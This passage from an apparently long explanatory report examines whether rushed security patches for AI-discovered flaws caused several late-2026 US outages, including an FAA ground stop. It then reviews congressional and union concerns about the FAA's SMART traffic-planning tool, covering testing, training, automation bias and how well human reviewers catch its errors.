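Microsoft's outage closely resembled the FAA's failure. In both cases a hidden flaw did no harm until several conditions coincided, and the failure then spread from machine to machine. Large networks often fail this way, because their operators usually find and fix the flaws that need only one condition, so the resemblance is not strong evidence of a common cause. Microsoft said it had no indication that the ground stop was related to its outage, according to The New York Times coverage that America 2.0 cites. Microsoft knew what had gone wrong in its own gateways,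 but it had no particular knowledge of the FAA's routers.

### Rushed fixes for flaws that AI found

The argument that patches caused the outages starts with AI tools, which make it faster and cheaper to find security flaws, so software companies issue more patches. Attackers have similar tools, so organizations feel they must install the patches quickly. As a result, organizations test the patches less, and sooner or later one breaks something important.

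Microsoft (2026) had warned customers in May that faster discovery of flaws would make "Patch Tuesday", its monthly release of fixes, larger. The October release fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. In November Microsoft fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security firm Qualys.

Bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) were among those who blamed patches. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both gave members of Congress this explanation, according to three people familiar with private conversations who spoke to The Washington Sun. The sources said the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems, and a congressional official added that organizations were trying to push through many patches at once. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence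 committee, also publicly pointed to the speed at which AI now finds flaws.

*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes two experts on how patches can disrupt systems. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said AI was helping companies find ten times more flaws and that some patches cause problems when organizations install them in bulk. Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of the security company A Security, said emergency patches reach core infrastructure within hours, "often without the full testing cycle", and change components that everything else relies on. Secretary of State Marco Rubio agreed that patching sometimes causes short-term disruption, but said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" that the outages were connected.

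The cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth made the most dramatic version of the argument, announcing a "vulnpocalypse" and a period of "unprecedented technological instability". Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, checked her claims against public data and found mixed support. The year's count of published software flaws passed 100,000 on November 13, by coincidence the day of the ground stop, and was more than double the total for 2025. But the records do not show whether AI found a given flaw, and the number that need urgent patching has not grown much. Perlroth said attackers now typically exploit a flaw seven days before a fix exists. The security firm VulnCheck, which measures from the date a flaw becomes public, found a median of 80 days to exploitation in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.

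Fewer urgent flaws would mean less need to rush, at least for organizations that know which patches matter. Many may not know, and an organization that installs everything at once takes on the risk of every patch in the batch. So it is quite plausible that the surge caused more failures overall. Whether it caused any of that week's well-known ones is another question. The explanations that Lichtenberg collected were these:

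| Outage | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Bug from a July update to gateway servers |
| FAA ground stop | Contractor replacing copper wiring with fiber |
| Chase | "Technical issue" |
| NSA classified network | "Temporary degradation" during routine maintenance |
| Apple | Faulty internal update |

None of these explanations mentions a security patch. Three are vague enough to include one, since a bank or an intelligence agency might well describe a failed patch as a technical issue or routine maintenance. The Microsoft case is a poor example, even though an update is most clearly to blame there. Microsoft wrote that the defect existed only in a configuration that its email service used, not in the standard version of Windows, so it was not simply a flaw in one of the monthly fixes that all customers receive. The defect also dated from July, long before the November rush.

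### Did a patch contribute to the ground stop?

Some commentators included the ground stop in the argument without examining its cause separately. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted it among seven outages in six days and called them "fixes, not attacks". Kuo (2026), in *Patch Me If You Can*, also linked it to the others, while noting that the official explanations were "frustratingly unremarkable". The claim attributed to banks and the NSA may not cover the ground stop, because it concerned "this week's" outages in an article published on Wednesday, November 18, and the ground stop had happened the Friday before. Stanciuc lists the ground stop with the others, but the quoted sources do not mention it, and neither a bank nor the NSA would have had much reason to know what was happening in the FAA's network.

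The best evidence for including it is Mullin's remark on Friday night that Duffy and the FAA had been putting patches into the system. He said this several days before the Washington Sun report, so he was not repeating it. He had also presumably just spoken to people dealing with the failure. But his department includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which tells federal agencies which flaws to patch urgently, so patches were probably already on his mind. He may have heard that L3Harris was "upgrading" something and used the word he knew best. He did not name a patch, a flaw or a product.

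L3Harris's account is evidence against a security patch having been involved. The company blames incompatible routers and a circuit upgrade, and does not mention a patch. It had a strong reason to mention one if it could, because Duffy was publicly blaming it for the ground stop, and an urgent patch that the government or a manufacturer had told it to install would have been an excellent excuse. HPE, which was defending its device, had the same incentive.

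The software change that L3Harris wants from a router manufacturer cannot be the patch that Mullin described, because L3Harris requested it after the outage.

The work in El Dorado was also too slow for an emergency patch. Itzchakov described fixes that go in within hours, but the El Dorado technician waited 23 days between attempts. The job was to replace an old line, which does not fix a software flaw. Clayton, the intelligence director, suggested a looser connection, telling Congress that old equipment is aging faster as computer systems become more capable. That may be true of the FAA's routers, but it is a reason to replace them, as L3Harris was doing.

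A patch could still have played a part that none of these accounts covers. If L3Harris had installed a security update on some of its routers in early November, and the update changed how they handled messages from new equipment, the patch would have helped cause the incompatibility. If an AI tool had found the flaw that the patch fixed, AI would have contributed very indirectly. No public evidence suggests that this happened. The software histories of the El Dorado and Amarillo devices and of the routers that failed would show every update and its date, and the manufacturers' release notes would show which ones were security fixes. ABC News reported that the Transportation Department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, and the inspector general could obtain those records.

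## What concerns about SMART remain?

Lawmakers and the controllers' union were criticizing SMART weeks before the ground stop, and their objections do not depend on it. They complain mainly that the FAA has not shown how it tested the tool and that the agency left out the people who have to work with SMART. There is also reason to doubt that the people who review SMART's recommendations will catch its mistakes.

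### The October letters from Congress

House Democrats sent two letters about SMART in October. In the first, dated October 9, more than two dozen lawmakers asked Duffy and Bedford to pause the tool. In *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, Shepardson (2026) names April McClain Delaney, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Don Beyer among them. The lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and they wanted answers by October 19. The FAA extended SMART nationwide three weeks after that deadline.

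The second letter, on October 13, was the audit request to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Most of the Democrats on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee signed it. Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, and André Carson led the request, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. They asked the GAO to do three things, as reported by Wilkinson (2026), in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*:

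- investigate how the FAA had managed the safety risks of SMART and related platforms
- identify the numerical measures the FAA uses to judge SMART's performance
- assess the FAA's strategy for developing and deploying it

The signers said that frontline safety staff had "little to no input" into SMART's development and had received limited training. They also feared that the tool could interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate" safety information.

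Concerns about hallucination are hard to assess without knowing whether SMART includes a language model. Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. He may have meant that it has no language model, or only that it cannot act on its own. The October 9 letter asked which models SMART uses, and a one-line public answer would show whether any of them is a language model.

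Everyone who signed these letters is a Democrat, and the opposition party has an obvious interest in criticizing one of the administration's showpiece projects. But at least one Republican has voiced the same general worry. AIN's *Lawmaker Advises Cautious Approach for AI in Aviation* (2025) reports that Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the House AI task force, supported using AI in aviation but warned in November 2025, before SMART became public, that people must verify AI's output.

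Beyer's case suggests that the FAA has better answers than it has published. He called for an immediate suspension on the day SMART launched. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that by October 2 he had had "a good conversation" with Bedford that eased some of his worries. A week later he still helped lead the request for a pause, and asked for independently verified testing, with the FAA sharing the results publicly.

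### Was SMART properly tested?

The October 9 letter posted by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) contains the most detailed public list of what the FAA has not explained. The lawmakers asked whether the agency had completed a Safety Risk Management Document, its formal record of a new system's hazards and the measures to control them. They also asked whether anyone had skipped or shortened a review to meet the September 21 launch date, and how accurate SMART is in severe weather, with poor data or during a system outage.

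Planners need SMART most in bad weather. A tool could be right 95 percent of the time over a year because most days are calm, and still be unreliable in the storms that cause the worst delays. The FAA would have to report SMART's accuracy on stormy days separately.

White House rules may already require much of this evidence. The Office of Management and Budget treats AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. An agency must test such AI before deployment, assess its impact with an independent review, and train its operators. The FAA could argue that SMART only plans traffic and does not control it, but the lawmakers read the rules as requiring the Transportation Department to put that conclusion in writing. So there should be either test documents or a written reason for not needing them, and the lawmakers asked for whichever exists.

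The FAA also seems to have cut its trial short. The lawmakers understood that the Washington launch on September 21 would begin a 90-day evaluation, with nationwide use to follow. That evaluation would have ended on December 20, but the FAA expanded SMART on November 10, 40 days earlier. The lawmakers had asked which measurements would count as success. Very good results can justify ending a trial early, but the FAA's November announcement gave only savings of time and fuel, which don't measure safety.

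In the FAA's June announcement, Buckendorf called the technology "commercially proven", which partly answers the charge that SMART is untested. Years of airline use would have exposed many ordinary software faults, but not necessarily those that appear only when one tool plans for many airlines at once. Airlines also had doubts, and the October 9 letter cites a Politico report in which industry officials said the tool was not yet "ready to immediately transform flight operations".

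The lawmakers also asked why the FAA had chosen Washington for the trial, which the letter said the agency had not explained to local officials. The area's airspace is among the busiest in the country, and in January 2025 an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Reagan National, killing 67 people. There are practical arguments for the choice, since the SMART specialists and the command center are both nearby and a quiet region would have been a less demanding test.

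### The controllers' union and the staff

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA) represents about 14,000 controllers, roughly 3,000 of them trainees. When SMART launched in September, the union said it had taken no part in designing or testing the tool. Its president, Nick Daniels, has described SMART much as the FAA does, saying it is "about preplanning, not about somehow separating airplanes". The union can accept that purpose and still object that nobody asked its members how the tool should work.

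Controllers could have told the developers things that are hard to learn from data. A route that looks empty on a traffic forecast may cross the climb path of departing aircraft after the wind changes. A sector, the piece of airspace that one controller or a small team handles, may be easy to manage when 15 aircraft are flying straight through and very hard when 10 are all turning. If the designers left out such details, SMART could make recommendations that look efficient but that local managers repeatedly have to reject.

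Training also matters because a manager who does not know what SMART's forecasts are based on cannot easily tell when to distrust them. The lawmakers wrote on October 9 that several sources had told them frontline staff learned of the rollout only days ahead, or not at all. This account is secondhand, and it may describe controllers who never see SMART and would need little training. It would be more troubling if it also applied to the facility managers who decide whether to accept SMART's recommendations.

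In November, lawmakers also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the speed of the rollout (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). The lawmakers have not published evidence, and the FAA declined to comment on their letter. If the reports are true, the retaliation would undermine the checks on SMART, because the FAA depends on its staff to report recommendations that turn out badly.

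### Can people catch SMART's mistakes?

Mike O'Donnell, a safety consultant and former top FAA official who spent 17 years at the agency, told Ortutay and Funk that SMART could be useful with proper guardrails. But he said there had to be "a way to verify and validate what it's doing", so that controllers don't receive wrong information. He didn't want the FAA to trust the tool much until it had repeatedly proved reliable, which he expected to take a while.

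ASI and the government reply that people make every decision. Buckendorf told NPR in October that the human operators "are the decider, they are the judge." Duffy said at the launch that a human would always manage American airspace. Three offices also review each recommendation before a controller acts on it.

This addresses the fear that an AI will direct aircraft by itself, but it does not fully address O'Donnell's question about how anyone would know that the advice was wrong. A person who can reject a recommendation still needs enough time and information to find a reason to reject it.

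People who have all of these may still accept a machine's advice too readily, a tendency called automation bias. They may follow bad advice even though other information in front of them contradicts it, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The second error would be particularly hard for SMART's reviewers to catch. If the software fails to predict an overload, it produces no recommendation, and the three offices have nothing to review.

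The October 9 letter cites a 2010 research review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They concluded that automation bias affects experts and beginners, whether they work alone or in teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The better training that lawmakers want would therefore be useful, but probably not sufficient.

The design of an AI assistant can greatly affect safety. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested AI advice with 23 pilots in simulations of real fatal accidents. A simple assistant that gave alerts sparingly, and without waiting for the pilot to ask, greatly improved safety. A naive version could increase the number of fatal accidents, even with a trained pilot at the controls, because its language model hallucinated.

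The experiment is only indirect evidence about SMART. It involved only 23 pilots, and SMART may not use a language model at all. A pilot in an emergency may have seconds to judge advice, while traffic planners often have much longer. Not every accident that follows bad advice is a case of automation bias, since a pilot who doubts the advice can still lose valuable time checking it. But the result counts against the idea that advice is harmless as long as a person makes the final decision.

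Having three offices review SMART's recommendations helps less if the offices rely on each other to catch mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SMART makes 20 bad recommendations. If each office independently catches 70 percent of the bad ones that reach it, 2.7 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three, an average of about 0.5 recommendations. If the second and third offices instead assume the first has done the checking, and each catches only 20 percent, about 19 percent (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8) get through. That is an average of nearly four bad recommendations, about seven times as many.

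The FAA could test how well its reviewers catch SMART's errors. In simulator sessions, it could mix deliberately wrong recommendations with real ones and count how many of the wrong ones each office rejects. It could also remove some correct warnings to see whether planners notice the overload on their own. To keep reviewers from relying on the software, it could at least sometimes have them sketch their own plan for a storm before they see SMART's.

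The lawmakers asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after their managers have accepted it, and whether the FAA records acceptances and overrides in its National Traffic Management Log or a similar record. Without these records, it would be hard to tell afterward whether a disruption resulted from SMART's advice or from a person's decision to ignore it.

### How a bad recommendation could cause harm

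SMART only gives advice, but when managers accept it, they change how many aircraft a controller has to handle. Controllers would keep those flights apart, though a planning error could make that job harder.

The average number of aircraft in a sector is the number that enter per hour multiplied by the time each one stays. Suppose a controller can comfortably handle 15 at once. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) SMART forecasts that a new route will bring 84 flights an hour through the sector, each staying 10 minutes, or a sixth of an hour. That averages 14 aircraft, so managers accept the route. But 92 flights an hour arrive, and each stays 12 minutes because pilots have to weave around clouds, so the average is 18.4. Traffic was about 10 percent higher than forecast and each stay was 20 percent longer, which together made the controller's workload nearly a third higher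 than forecast.

The controller would probably refuse new aircraft for a while. Controllers in neighboring sectors would then have to slow their flights or put them in holding patterns, and those sectors could become crowded too. Meanwhile, the first controller would have less time for each aircraft and might take longer to notice that a pilot had misheard an altitude. Such mistakes rarely lead to a collision, because controllers and aircraft have other protections, but overload reduces the safety margin.

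If SMART errs in the other direction, it causes delays. Suppose an airport can take 60 arrivals an hour, and 60 flights an hour are due for the next two hours. SMART wrongly predicts that a storm will reduce capacity, so planners allow only 50 an hour. After two hours, 20 flights are waiting. If demand then drops to 40 an hour and planners lift the limit, the backlog takes another hour to clear. In total, the flights lose 30 hours, as much time as the FAA said SMART saved on all 180 rerouted flights in the Washington trial.

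Planners made both kinds of mistake long before SMART, and they should now make fewer if its forecasts are better than theirs. The new risk is that many facilities may make the same mistake at once. When planners at different facilities misjudge a storm independently, some let in too much traffic and others too little, so the errors partly cancel out. If they all rely on one overly optimistic forecast, they may all let in too much traffic on the same afternoon.

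### Where the audit and SMART stand now

SMART appears to have stayed in service since the ground stop. The FAA has not announced a pause, and Larsen and 23 other House Democrats still treated the tool as in use when they wrote to the agency again on November 24. They criticized the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and said they had received no substantive proof that the FAA had validated it first.

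This time they asked for the data behind the validation and an explanation of how air traffic control would cope if SMART failed. For now, planners may be able to simply go back to the methods they used until September. That will become harder as they get used to the tool and the FAA retires the older planning system.

The lawmakers set a deadline of November 30. The FAA said it would respond to them directly, and neither side appears to have published a reply. There is also no public sign that the GAO has agreed to the audit or begun it. Even if the audit starts soon, quick results are unlikely because GAO audits often take many months.

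The deadline fell one day before Bedford testified to the aviation subcommittee of Larsen's committee, where members could have asked him about SMART. Skinner (2026), in *FAA Upgrade Called ‘Absolute Failure’ During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing*, reports no question about it. Her account focuses on the wider modernization program, for which the administration wants another $50.1 billion. Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican, complained that the FAA had spent billions on an earlier program, NextGen, and deployed less than 20 percent of it. Bedford assured him that the new program would not repeat this.

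At the Senate hearing the next day, senators asked Duffy about the decision to stop flights and the same funding request, according to Aero Crew News' *Senate Grills Duffy on November Ground Stop, ATC Modernization Accountability* (2026). Lawmakers may have raised SMART at either hearing without reporters mentioning it, but it was evidently not a main topic.
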